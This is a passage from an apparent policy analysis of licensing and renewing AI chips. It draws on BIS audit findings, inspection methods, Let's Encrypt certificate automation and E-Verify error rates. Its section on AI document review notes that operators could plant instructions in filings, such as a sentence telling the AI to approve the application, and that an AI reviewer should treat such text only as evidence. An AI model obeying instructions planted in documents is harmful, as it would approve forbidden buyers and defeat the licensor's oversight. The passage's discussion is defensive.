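Operating licenses would make it harder to pass off a warehouse full of boxed chips as a data center. Under export controls, an inspector who finds the right number of boxes may have little reason to object. Under operating licenses, a boxed chip doesn't need a license because it isn't computing, so the licensor could list it as a spare and issue no license files until the operator installs it.

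### How many inspections BIS carries out

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The bureau made 54 before shipment and 1,786 afterward. Export control officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of the checks.

Those checks covered every kind of product that BIS controls. Visiting each of the example fleet's 2,000 sites once a year would take more visits than all the post-shipment checks BIS made that year. Each visit would probably take longer than a typical check, because inspectors would have to test dozens or hundreds of chips instead of confirming that a company has, say, one machine tool.

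### The May 2026 audit

Two recent audits suggest that BIS has trouble processing the results it already gets. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026) examined checks relating to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS had rated 544 of these 676 checks favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. The auditors reviewed all the unfavorable and unverified checks and 25 of the favorable ones, 157 in total.

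For 111 of the 157, BIS's case system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence. When the auditors asked, staff supplied additional documents for 79 of these, but for seven they found nothing, not even the report of the visit. Supervisors decide the final rating, sometimes without having seen the photographs, emails or shipping documents, and the auditors questioned whether such ratings were accurate. A licensor would need that evidence in the renewal file before it stopped anyone's chips.

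BIS often failed to act promptly on bad ratings. Its staff are supposed to open an investative lead after an unfavorable check, but hadn't done so for 7 of the 38. They are also supposed to add the parties in an unverified check to a watch list within days. They did this on time in only 26 of the 94 cases, took more than a year in 23 and never did it in 15. The longest delay was 706 days. If a licensor took that long to act on a failed inspection, it would renew the site's licenses seven times in the meantime.

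The auditors also found little consistency in how BIS chose whom to visit. One specialist searched shipments up to 12 months old and another went back five years. Most specialists didn't indicate that they used the agency's targeting guidelines, and one wasn't familiar with them. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack."

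The auditors made six recommendations:

1. Write down how staff should select checks, keep evidence and follow up.
2. Train specialists and supervisors in the new procedures.
3. Study the cost of replacing manual work with automated tools.
4. Use a systematic method for choosing checks.
5. Make supervisors verify follow-up actions before closing a case.
6. Assess how many high-risk shipments BIS should check.

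BIS accepted four of the auditors' recommendations. It rejected the cost study as redundant because it was already working on automated tools, and the auditors treated that recommendation as implemented. It also refused to assess how many checks it should carry out, arguing that an arbitrary target would encourage staff to rush. The auditors asked it to reconsider, noting that BIS already sets annual targets.

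BIS's concern about rushing is reasonable, since an officer with a quota might well count stickers instead of switching on servers. But a licensor couldn't avoid choosing a number, because it would have to decide how old an inspection result could be and still support a renewal.

BIS also blamed limited resources. During the period it had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, and two US-based agents who traveled to other countries. It argued that the checks were effective because almost 20 percent of those relating to Russia and Belarus had results other than favorable. The percentage is correct, but 94 of those 132 results were unverified, meaning BIS had failed to establish what happened. BIS had also aimed the checks at suspicious shipments, so the figure is a poor measure of how often ordinary buyers break the rules.

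### The June 2026 audit

Checks can also get lost before anyone rates them. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) reviewed 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong that BIS had approved in fiscal years 2020 through 2024. It found 99 still open in the case system after months or years.

BIS had never carried out 23 of those 99 checks, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. The other 76 had passed the deadlines for closing a case. Specialists have 10 days to submit a favorable result to a supervisor and 5 days for any other result, but 38 cases had been open for more than a year. Because of the delays, staff had failed to start preliminary investigations in 5 cases and had failed to put parties with bad results on the watch list in 13.

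The cause was a case system that can't alert anyone to an overdue check, so supervisors have to open the records one at a time. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors.

The auditors recommended that supervisors routinely track each check from approval to closure and report unfinished cases and follow-up actions to the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement. BIS agreed to both. It disputed the conclusion that it had not taken adequate action to enforce export controls for China, arguing that the audit covered only one part of its enforcement work. The auditors replied that end-use checks are the main way BIS verifies that goods haven't been diverted.

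If 2,000 annual site visits went the same way, about 72 would never take place and another 237 would produce late results. The licensor would have to either delay those renewals, which would punish operators for its own backlog, or grant them without inspection results. It could limit the harm by having inspectors enter the identity of any missing chip on the day of the visit. That would block the chip's next license file while a supervisor reviewed the rest of the findings.

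The 642 checks covered a tiny share of the 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong, about one check for every 14,600 exports. In its reply to the May audit, BIS objected to this kind of comparison because most US exports are outside its authority or pose little risk. A chip licensor couldn't make the same argument, because its registry would include only sites with chips the government considered sensitive.

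### Video inspections

Video would let inspectors see more sites without traveling. Avellar and Grunewald describe two versions. The operator could install fixed cameras that the inspector can view remotely, or an employee could carry a camera through the building while the inspector says where to go, which racks to open and which serial numbers to show.

They rate both as "medium" in effectiveness, compared with "high" for a physical inspection. The main new danger is that software could replace the live picture with a convincing fake. Inspectors can make this harder by controlling the video connection and asking for unscripted actions, such as holding up a code the inspector has just supplied. Fixed cameras can carry cryptographic certificates that identify them, and the operator can place each one in view of another so that tampering shows up on video.

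Even genuine video can show a replica. To check for this, the inspector could ask an employee to unplug the server on screen and see whether the chip stops answering challenges. An accomplice watching the video could switch off the real chip at the same moment, so this test would work best with a location check. Video seems most useful for following up a small discrepancy at a site that inspectors have already visited.

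### Random return requests

The licensor could also have chips brought in for inspection instead of sending inspectors out. Avellar and Grunewald propose picking chips at random from a registry and requiring their owners to ship them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check each chip and send it back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or a visit.

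This method has been rated "high" in effectiveness, though nobody currently uses it to enforce export controls. Meeting the 48-hour deadline doesn't fully prove where a chip was, because a smuggler may have time to fly a few chips back from China. Doing that repeatedly for randomly chosen chips would be expensive and risky.

Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centers already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which about 0.45 percent were replaced each year, and suggest that BIS could lend out spare chips while it examines the originals. The burden depends on the sample size. Requesting 59 chips from each of the 2,000 sites once a year would mean shipping 118,000 chips, about five times the number that operators would replace anyway at the 0.45 percent rate.

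Requesting one chip per site at each quarterly renewal would be more manageable, at 8,000 requests a year. If an operator had sold 5 percent of its chips at each of five sites, it would face 20 requests a year, with a 64 percent chance that at least one was for a chip it had sold. Embassies would still need secure storage and people trained to recognize replicas and swapped serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

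Under Petrie's basic design, a returned chip would also need a new license file, which the licensor should issue automatically once the chip passes.

### Nuclear inspections and undeclared sites

The IAEA has a few hundred inspectors for more than a thousand nuclear sites. Between visits, it monitors sites with equipment such as surveillance cameras in containers that reveal tampering. Avellar and Grunewald also describe a system that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items. Someone trying to remove a server secretly would have to evade both. The IAEA's cameras aren't commercially available, so a chip licensor would have to find or develop an equivalent.

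The IAEA's experience in Iraq shows the risk of relying too much on visits to declared sites. Avellar and Grunewald write that the agency's early heavy reliance on routine facility inspections contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to consider a country's nuclear capabilities as a whole, using a much broader range of information.

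For chips, the equivalent failure would be to confirm every chip at 2,000 registered sites while a large data center elsewhere ran on smuggled chips that never received the licensing firmware. More thorough visits to the registered sites wouldn't find that data center, so the licensor would need other evidence, such as shipping records, unusual electricity use and tips from employees.

The licensing agency would also have to divide its visits between suspicious sites and randomly chosen ones. With only 500 visits a year, it might make 250 of each. Every registered site, including those run by companies with perfect paperwork, would then have at least a one-in-eight chance of a visit each year.

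## Automatic renewal and referral to a human reviewer

Automatic renewal means that software applies fixed rules to a complete renewal file and issues the licenses if the file satisfies every rule. The same file always gets the same result, and an operator who knows the rules can predict it.

A risk score is less predictable. A program combines many facts about an operator into one number, usually by comparing the operator with past cases, and the licensor examines more closely any operator whose score is above a chosen level. A new chip licensor would have no past cases to compare with. BIS's end-use checks would be a poor substitute because BIS aims them at shipments that already look suspicious.

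An AI document reader can extract facts from a lease or a shareholder register and recommend a decision. It can handle documents too varied for fixed rules, but it may give a different answer if it reads the same document twice, and a dishonest operator can write documents designed to get a favorable recommendation.

Fixed rules should therefore be used to decide as many renewals as possible. A risk score or an AI recommendation could be a good reason to refer a file to a human reviewer, but not a good reason to stop 2,500 chips from running.

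### A decision procedure

One workable set of rules, with thresholds chosen for illustration, would run as follows:

1. **Completeness.** The file has all four parts, each with a signature and a recent enough date. If something is missing, the software tells the operator what to send.
2. **Registry.** Every chip in the application belongs to this operator at this site, and no other site claims it.
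3. **Location.** At least 99 percent of the running chips replied within the time limit. Chips that didn't reply get no license file yet.
4. **Usage.** The operator's chip-hours don't exceed what the registered chips could supply, and the chips' signed counters agree with its logs.
5. **Declaration.** No name matches a government list, and the owners, directors and purpose haven't changed.
6. **Inspections.** The latest result is recent enough, with no unresolved discrepancy and no refusal to admit inspectors.

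The software should run all six checks even if the first one fails, so that the operator learns about every problem at once. It then chooses one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | When it applies | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The file passes every check | They get licenses for the quarter |
| Renew for a short term | Evidence is missing or unclear, and the operator can probably supply it | They get four weeks |
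| Refer | A change or contradiction needs judgment | They keep running while a reviewer decides, unless there is an urgent threat |
| Propose refusal | The file shows a clear breach, such as a refused inspection | A reviewer must confirm the refusal before the licensor withholds licenses |

A site shouldn't get two short renewals in a row without a person reading its file. Otherwise an operator could avoid an awkward question indefinitely by promising at each renewal to answer it the next month.

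Bureau of Industry and Security regulations provide for a decision on an export license application only if it is properly completed and includes the required documents. An exporter with an incomplete application has to wait before shipping. Under Petrie's design, waiting could stop chips that are already working, because a chip without a new license halts whether the licensor has refused the renewal application or hasn't read it yet.

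The operator should apply early. If it applied two-thirds of the way through a 91-day license, a reviewer would have about 30 days before any chip stopped. But if the licensor also issued the new license files that early, the operator would hold up to 121 days of licensed computing that nobody could revoke. It would be safer to decide on day 61 and release the files around day 88.

### Three renewal files

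The simplest file comes from a site where all 2,500 chips reply in time. The operator billed 4.6 million of the 5.5 million available chip-hours and logged the rest as idle. The declaration hasn't changed, and inspectors confirmed a sample of 59 chips five months ago. The software renews the licenses without anyone at the licensor reading the file.

A competent shell company could produce a clean renewal file. The licensor should send a few clean files to reviewers at random, partly because it would otherwise have little idea how often the rules approve the wrong operator. If reviewers read 2 percent of the example fleet's 8,000 site renewals, they would see at most 160 clean files a year.

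At another site, 12 of the 2,500 chips do not respond. The site passes because the other 2,488 are 99.5 percent of the total, but the software withholds license files from the 12. A typical site replaces only about a quarter of that number of chips every three months. But many servers hold eight chips, so one dead server and four ordinary faults would account for all 12.

Before it involves anyone, the software can check whether the unresponsive chips share a server, arrived in the same shipment or stopped replying in the same hour. It then gives the operator two weeks to account for them. A repaired chip that replies gets its license file that day. If all 12 came from one shipment, stopped replying overnight and have no fault reports, the software refers them to a reviewer while the rest of the site keeps its licenses.

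The rules should also look at reported failures over a full year. An operator that knew the 99 percent threshold could sell 12 chips every quarter and report them as broken. That would be 48 chips a year, compared with the 12 or 13 or so expected from the repair rate assumed earlier.

At the last site, every chip replies and the usage figures match, but a holding company in Singapore bought the operator a month ago. No name in the declaration is on a government list. The holding company belongs to an investment fund that hasn't named its investors.

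Software can easily detect this change but can't interpret it. The reviewer would have to find out, perhaps from registers in several countries, who controls the fund and whether any of them is a restricted party. The November 2026 rule already requires data centers to ask their customers similar questions, so some operators should know how to answer.

If the reviewer needs more time, the licensor can extend the licenses by four weeks. The extension keeps an honest buyer's business running, but it would also give a forbidden buyer up to 1.68 million chip-hours. It also uses up another fuse in each chip, so the licensor couldn't grant one at every renewal.

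### Who decides and who signs

After a reviewer or the software approves a site, the licensor still has to sign 2,500 files. Signing requires no judgment, but it uses a secret key, and anyone who stole that key could license any chip.

Petrie would have chip makers deliver the signed files but not decide who gets them. That way, a chip maker couldn't approve a license by accident, and the regulator wouldn't have to maintain much of the delivery system. Operators should probably also be able to download files directly from the licensor, in case a chip maker's servers fail.

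His proposal to require signatures from two-thirds of a group of regulators would make theft much harder. With six regulators, a thief would need four keys. But any three regulators could stop the whole fleet by declining to sign, so every member would have to trust the others not to use that power in an unrelated dispute.

Extra signatures don't improve the decisions unless the other regulators check something. If they sign whatever the first regulator sends, their signatures only protect the key. If all six read every file, they do the same work six times. A sensible compromise would be for each regulator to run the fixed rules independently on its own computer and have its staff review only the referrals.

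Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, considers the opposite danger, that someone destroys the keys. No one could then issue licenses, and every chip would eventually stop for good. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places and using hardware security modules, which sign files without revealing the key. He would also use different keys for different batches of chips. If each batch in the example fleet had 100,000 chips, there would be 50 keys, and a thief who stole one could license only 2 percent of the fleet.

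The same paper recommends that licenses last long enough, for example several days, to allow time to restore a broken connection between the chips and the licensor. In an emergency, someone could send the license files by satellite or carry them to the site on a storage device.

Its more secure chip design would need far more signatures, because thousands of small circuits inside each chip would each need a license before doing their part of the work. At 1,000 circuits per chip and two licenses per circuit per day, the example fleet would need 10 billion signatures a day, or about 116,000 a second. The quarterly files in the simpler design average less than one a second. The licensor could still decide on each site once a quarter and let computers sign under that approval.

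### How web certificates renew

Web security certificates are probably the best working example of automatic renewal on this scale. A certificate is a signed file that links a website's domain name to a public key, so a browser can open an encrypted connection to the right site. It expires on a fixed date, and visitors may see a warning if the owner doesn't replace it in time.

The largest certificate issuer is Let's Encrypt, a free service run by a nonprofit. By late 2025 it was frequently issuing ten million certificates a day (Let's Encrypt, 2025). At that rate, issuing the 20 million license files that the example fleet needs in a year would take two days.

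Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Encrypt*, describe ACME, the protocol that makes this possible. A typical renewal has four steps:

1. Software on the website's server requests a certificate for a domain name.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, for example to put a particular piece of text at a set address on the website.
3. Let's Encrypt visits the address. If the text is there, whoever made the request controls the site.
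4. Let's Encrypt signs the certificate, and the server installs it.

Let's Encrypt uses separate parts of its system to check the applicant's response to a challenge, decide whether the applicant has proved enough, and sign the certificate with a key in a hardware security module. The software also tests every certificate against technical standards and won't issue one that triggers even a minor warning. Certificates go into public logs, where outsiders can look for ones that shouldn't have been issued.

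Staff cannot create a certificate by hand or make an exception. Aas and colleagues explain that human error had often caused other issuers to grant certificates wrongly. A chip licensor needs people to judge difficult cases, but it could still keep them away from the signing key. A reviewer would record a finding, and the usual software would issue the licenses. The licensor could also log every signature so that auditors could spot any license issued without an approval.

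### Shorter certificates and fresher evidence

In April 2025, issuers and browser makers voted 29 to 0, with five abstentions, for the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which cuts the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. The limit falls to 200 days in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*).

The ballot's main argument is that a certificate describes the facts on the day it is issued and becomes less reliable as those facts change. Issuers can revoke a certificate early, but browsers don't always detect the revocation. Petrie's offline chips can't detect one at all, so a licensor has even more reason to keep license periods short.

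Let's Encrypt issues 90-day certificates by default and offers six-day ones to anyone who wants them, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. It chose 90 days to encourage automation while leaving manual renewal possible. The default will fall to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028, according to *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*. Renewing every 60 days will then be too infrequent, so Let's Encrypt suggests renewing about two-thirds of the way through each certificate's life.

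The rules also limit how old the evidence behind a certificate can be. Under the ballot, issuers will eventually be able to rely on a domain check for only 10 days, but on other identity information for 398 days. Let's Encrypt plans to cut its own limit for domain checks from 30 days to seven hours.

A chip licensor could likewise set a separate age limit for each kind of evidence. It might require a location check from the past week and a list of owners from the past quarter, but accept an inspection from the past year. Repeating a location check takes little work because computers do it, whereas a new inspection requires sending someone to the building.

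### The 2020 checking error

A mistake in automatic rules can affect millions of decisions before anyone notices. Domain owners can publish a CAA record, which names the issuers allowed to give them certificates. An issuer must check this record within the eight hours before it issues a certificate. One certificate can cover several domains, so Let's Encrypt's software sometimes had to recheck several records.

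Because of a bug, when ten domains needed a new check, the software picked one and checked it ten times. Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) reports that the bug had probably been there for about seven months, since July 2019. Staff stopped all issuance two minutes after confirming the problem and had a fix running about two hours later.

The bug affected 3,048,289 certificates, according to Let's Encrypt (2020), though about a million duplicated others on the list. Industry rules gave Let's Encrypt only a few days to revoke them all. By the deadline, it had revoked 1,706,505 certificates whose owners had already replaced them. It left more than a million others in place, because most posed no security risk and revoking them might have broken many websites.

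A bug in Let's Encrypt's software made it skip a required check before issuing some certificates. The check would usually not have changed the decision to issue. When Let's Encrypt found the bug, 445 of the affected certificates, or about one in 6,850, were for domains whose records forbade it to issue them, and it gave priority to revoking these.

A chip licensor could easily make the same kind of mistake. Suppose its software tested one chip 2,500 times instead of testing 2,500 chips once each. Every site with at least one working chip might pass, and the operators would receive licenses for chips they had already sold. The licensor couldn't revoke those licenses afterward. To catch such bugs early, it could regularly submit invented files with known faults, such as one for a site missing 50 of its 2,500 chips, and stop issuing licenses if the software approved any of them.

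Stopping renewals is much safer when operators have time left on their current licenses. On May 8, 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates at 18:37 UTC and had resumed by 21:03, according to Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026). Two of its own certificates, which connect its newer system to its older one, were missing a field. According to Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026), the websites' certificates still met the rules, but some might not have worked properly with the older system. Let's Encrypt signaled the affected websites' software to renew their certificates early. Chip operators that applied for renewal a month early could also get through a few hours' interruption without losing any computing.

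### Where the comparison fails

A computer can test directly whether an applicant controls a domain. The applicant has to put the right text on the website, and a basic certificate requires nothing else. Checking a chip's location is similar, except that slow replies are hard to interpret. No equivalent test would show whether a data center's customer is designing medicines or weapons.

Even the certificate industry can't fully automate checks on who an applicant is. Some certificates also confirm the organization behind a website, and Aas and colleagues note that these take much longer to issue because people have to submit and verify documents. Let's Encrypt doesn't offer them and checks only that the applicant controls the domain, partly because it can't fully automate any other kind of check.

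A fraudster who controls a domain can get a valid Let's Encrypt certificate for a fake bank website. Aas and colleagues list phishing among the problems Let's Encrypt has not solved. Let's Encrypt can accept this because its job is to encrypt connections, not to vet the people who run websites. A chip licensor that took the same position would issue licenses to forbidden customers as readily as to universities.

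Machine tests can also rest on false assumptions. One of Let's Encrypt's challenges relied on web hosting companies to stop customers from uploading certificates for domains they didn't own. In early 2018 a researcher showed that many did not, so a customer could have obtained a certificate for someone else's website. Let's Encrypt immediately disabled the challenge and later replaced it. A location check has a similar weakness in a shared building, because it can confirm that a chip is there without showing which tenant is using it.

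### The proposed BIS platform

Avellar and Grunewald propose an online compliance platform for BIS that would automate much of the paperwork. Exporters, cloud companies and auditors would upload their documents, and large language models would do much of the reviewing. Inspectors would also upload their reports, which could inform license renewals.

For customer checks, the platform would compare each submission with export licenses, shipping records and counts of serial numbers. It would flag duplicates, reports about the wrong building, and customers who had passed a reporting threshold without a customer check on file. BIS officers would then review all high-risk submissions and decide what to do. To make the comparisons easier, auditors would submit the customer's identity, owners, sites and intended use in a standard machine-readable format.

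This is close to what a chip licensor would need, but the standard report's overall risk rating could be unreliable. An accredited auditor or a commercial screening platform rates the risk as low, medium or high. If the exporter pays for the report, the preparer may be tempted to choose "medium" so that the file doesn't automatically go to an officer. The licensor should therefore use its own rules to decide which files to refer, and treat the rating as one more piece of evidence.

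### AI document review

Published tests give only limited evidence of how well AI would do this work. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening*, Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 on descriptions of British research projects, using the United Kingdom's list of controlled exports. After assessing more than 1,400 outputs, they concluded that the models could help with early screening but needed structured instructions and human oversight. Both models are now well behind the best available, so the results probably understate what AI can do today.

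The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* recommends testing models on the kinds of documents BIS receives, such as manufacturers' datasheets and end-use letters, rather than just asking a chatbot a few questions. It also recommends including many unusual cases. A model's product classifications are easier to grade than its judgments of customers, because an expert can usually check a chip's performance against a rule but may never learn whether the claims in an end-use letter were true.

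The clearest recent report of AI helping a licensing agency is *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026), which quotes Basia Sall, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's chief data officer. There seems to be no similar public account of BIS using AI to review export licenses in 2026. If a chip licensor inside the Commerce Department did so, it would have to disclose the system in the department's *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory*, which covers current and planned uses of AI that are not classified or sensitive.

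A cautious licensor could have the AI extract the facts and have software apply fixed rules to them. For the site with a new owner, the AI might read 60 pages of company filings, list each shareholder's stake and quote the line where it found each figure. The software would add up the stakes, and the reviewer could check the quotations instead of reading all the filings. The AI should treat everything in the filings as evidence and not follow any instructions in them, such as a sentence telling it to approve the application.

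Automation saves little time if senior officials insist on seeing every file. BIS handles more than a hundred licenses a day, many of them routine, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. People familiar with the matter said the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every one. The example fleet would add 32 site renewals each working day. A licensor could let a senior official hold a renewal for a stated reason, but if the official hasn't decided before the site's licenses run out, the site should automatically get a four-week extension.

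## Error rates

A wrongful refusal denies renewal to an operator who met the conditions, and a wrongful renewal grants it to one who didn't. A missing or late file is neither, because the licensor hasn't decided anything yet. Under Petrie's design the chips stop whether renewal is refused or the file is late, so the difference may not matter to an operator. The licensor should still count the two separately, because treating every halted chip as a refusal would mix bad judgments with late paperwork in its error rate. It should also record how many chips stopped while a complete file sat unread, since the licensor is responsible for that delay.

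A flagged file goes to a reviewer, so a false flag leads to a wrongful refusal only if the reviewer upholds it.

### One failed chip in a thousand

Suppose a location check wrongly fails 0.1 percent of chips, perhaps because of slow connections. In the example fleet, 5,000 chips would fail each quarter, an average of 2.5 per site. If the failures are independent, the chance that a site has at least one is

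1 − 0.999<sup>2,500</sup> ≈ 0.92

Each quarter, about 1,836 of the 2,000 sites would have at least one chip fail, so a rule that every chip must pass is unworkable. A better location check probably wouldn't make the rule workable, because for 95 percent of honest sites to pass, the check could wrongly fail no more than about one chip in 49,000.

A 99 percent pass mark solves the problem for sites. A site would miss it only with 26 or more failures, which almost never happens by chance when the average is 2.5. The 5,000 chips that failed would still have to pass before they got their license files. If a second attempt were independent of the first, only about five would fail again. But if half of them had failed for a lasting reason, such as an indirect network route, about 2,500 would fail again.

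Small tests provide little information about error rates this low. Tee and Happel found no errors in their paired fingerprint runs, but their confidence interval includes error rates that would produce up to 75,000 errors across 5 million chips.

Small error rates also add up over several checks and renewals. If six independent checks each wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest sites, nearly 6 percent of those sites would have at least one flag. Even at a false-flag rate of 2 percent per renewal, an honest operator with five sites, each renewed four times a year, would have a 33 percent chance of at least one false flag a year.

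### Why most flags would be false

Suppose 20 of the 2,000 sites have diverted chips. The checks flag 90 percent of those sites and 2 percent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Renewed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| 20 diverting sites | 18 | 2 |
| 1,980 honest sites | about 40 | about 1,940 |

Roughly two in three flags are wrong. The checks are fairly accurate, but there are 99 honest sites for every diverting one, so the small percentage of honest sites flagged by mistake outnumbers the diverting sites caught. If the licensor refused to renew the license of any flagged site, it would stop 100,000 chips at honest sites and 45,000 at diverting ones. The two diverting sites that passed the checks would have their licenses renewed for another quarter.

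The share of flags that are false depends heavily on how common diversion is, which the licensor doesn't know in advance. With 200 diverting sites, the same checks would produce 180 true flags and 36 false ones. With only two, more than 95 percent of the flags would be false. A regime that deterred diversion would therefore have less reliable flags, and its reviewers might stop taking them seriously.

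Stricter rules would catch more diversion but also flag more honest sites. If they caught 19 of the 20 diverting sites and flagged 5 percent of honest ones, the licensor would catch one more diverting site and get about 60 more false flags.

Human review is a better remedy. Suppose reviewers dismiss 90 percent of the false flags and uphold 90 percent of the true ones. The licensor would then refuse about 16 diverting sites and four honest ones. It would also renew about four diverting sites instead of two, because reviewers would wrongly clear some that the software had caught. Refusing the four honest sites would wrongly stop 10,000 chips, instead of 100,000.

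### E-Verify as a measured example

E-Verify, which US employers use to check whether new hires may legally work, has faced the same problem on a very large scale. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) runs it with help from the Social Security Administration. A check works roughly as follows:

1. The employer enters the worker's name, date of birth, Social Security number and other details.
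2. The software compares them with Social Security records and, for noncitizens and some naturalized citizens, with immigration records.
3. If the records match and show that the worker is authorized, the system confirms the worker almost instantly. Otherwise, USCIS staff may search further records, usually within a day.
4. If the system still can't confirm the worker, it issues a "tentative nonconfirmation," or mismatch, which the worker can contest.
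5. A mismatch that the worker doesn't resolve becomes a final nonconfirmation. The employer must then dismiss the worker or risk penalties.

In *E-Verify*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Jenks (2025) reports that the system handled 43,495,876 cases in fiscal year 2024 and confirmed 98.32 percent of them almost instantly. The Independent reports that these automatic confirmations include some that took up to 24 hours. E-Verify confirmed another 72,121 workers after a mismatch, or about one in 600 of all confirmed workers.

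That left about 657,000 cases. Workers didn't contest the mismatch in 234,660 of them, and contested it and lost in 7,323. The other 414,966 were unresolved or still in process, a category that includes workers who left the job. Jenks, who campaigns for mandatory E-Verify, says an uncontested mismatch generally means the worker was unauthorized. That may be true in most cases, but some authorized workers never learn they have a mismatch. The official figures record only how cases ended, so they don't show how many of these workers were authorized.

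### Errors in both directions

Westat, a research company, tried to estimate that. Its December 2009 evaluation, published on the E-Verify website, covers about 1.7 million cases from April through June 2008. It estimates the share of all cases in each group:

| | Confirmed at first | Not confirmed at first |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized workers | 93.1% | 0.7% |
| Unauthorized workers | 3.3% | 2.9% |

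E-Verify gave the right initial answer in about 96 percent of cases. It wrongly failed to confirm about 0.8 percent of authorized workers (plausible range 0.6 to 1.0 percent), but wrongly confirmed about 54 percent of unauthorized workers (plausible range 37 to 64 percent).

A single accuracy figure can therefore be misleading. In the chip example, a licensor that renewed every site's license without checking it would be right 99 percent of the time, while the checks described above would be right about 98 percent.

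About one in five of the workers E-Verify didn't confirm at first were authorized to work. That share of false flags is much lower than in the chip example, mainly because unauthorized workers made up about 6 percent of all E-Verify cases, while only 1 percent of the example's sites are diverting chips.

Most of the wrong confirmations came from identity fraud. If an unauthorized worker uses the details of a real person who is authorized to work, the details match the government's records. A shell company with genuine registration papers would get past a chip licensor in much the same way, and more accurate matching wouldn't help.

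Westat's *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* (2012) followed 8.2 million fiscal year 2009 cases to the end of the process. It found that 0.3 percent of the workers E-Verify confirmed had first received a mismatch, and it estimated that 6 percent of final nonconfirmations went to authorized workers. USCIS's *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* puts the number of final nonconfirmations at about 191,000, so 6 percent would be roughly 11,500 people. However, the same summary says that about 176,000 were correct, which leaves about 15,000 wrong.

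The evaluation also supports having people review flagged cases before anyone acts on them. Among the cases that USCIS handled, 90 percent of final nonconfirmations were correct. Westat estimated that only 58 percent would have been correct if staff had not searched further records.

These estimates are now old. Hahn (2025), testifying in *E-Verify* for the National Immigration Law Center, which opposes expanding the system, calls the 2012 study the most recent independent evaluation. She accepts that error rates have fallen since then, but notes that no current figures from outside reviewers are available. The 2024 data are consistent with a decline, since the rate of mismatches among confirmed workers was about 0.17 percent, down from 0.3 percent in 2009.

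### Who bore the errors, and how they contested them

The average error rate was low, but rates differed widely between groups. Among workers E-Verify confirmed in fiscal year 2009, 0.2 percent of US citizens had first received a mismatch, compared with 0.7 percent of permanent residents and 4.2 percent of other authorized noncitizens, according to Westat. Hahn cites an earlier Westat finding that the rate was 3.2 percent for naturalized citizens and 0.1 percent for US-born citizens.

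Most of this comes from out-of-date records. People who become citizens often don't realize they should tell the Social Security Administration, and people who marry don't always report a new name. At the time of the study, changing a name in USCIS records and getting new documents cost $330 to $460, which discouraged people from doing it.

Chip operators that often change owners, or that have documents from several countries, would probably also get more than their share of false flags. An overall rate of 2 percent could mean 1 percent for large American cloud companies and 10 percent for new firms in Southeast Asia. The licensor should publish its error rates by country, operator size and chip model, since the average would hide such differences.

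Many workers lost the chance to correct a mistake because their employers didn't tell them about it. Westat assumed that employers properly informed 70 percent of the authorized workers who received mismatches, and that 92 percent of those workers then contested successfully. On those assumptions, more than a third of the wrong mismatches became final. Westat estimated that if every employer had explained the mismatch and how to contest it, 99 percent of final nonconfirmations would have been correct instead of 94 percent.

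A chip licensor would send notices directly to the operator, which removes the most obvious weakness, but a notice can still go to an employee who has left. The licensor should have at least two contacts for each site and should also notify the chips' owner if that is a different company.

Workers who do hear about a mismatch have eight working days to contact the Social Security Administration or the Department of Homeland Security, often in person. Employers may not dismiss them while the case is pending. Hahn cites 2012 figures in which more than a third of contested cases took longer than eight working days to resolve.

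Finding the faulty record can be the hardest part of correcting an error. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that workers had limited ways to identify which Homeland Security record had caused a mismatch, and had to use methods such as formal requests under the Privacy Act. A chip operator would have the same trouble if the licensor said only that the location check failed, without specifying the chips, the landmark and the time of the test.

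Final results are even harder to undo. Westat noted that E-Verify didn't allow staff to replace a final nonconfirmation from USCIS after the deadline, even if the worker later proved to be authorized. USCIS said in its summary that it was developing a way to review such cases, but in 2025 Hahn told Congress that workers still had no formal appeal.

USCIS also defines "error" more narrowly than a worker would. If a worker's records differ, it counts the mismatch as correct, even if the worker was authorized all along. That is a sensible way to test the software, but it leaves out most of the harm. A chip licensor could make its error rate look low in the same way. If an operator reported a move on time and the licensor's staff forgot to update the registry, the software would correctly find that the chips' location didn't match the registry, but refusing the renewal would still be wrongful.

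### Many failures at once

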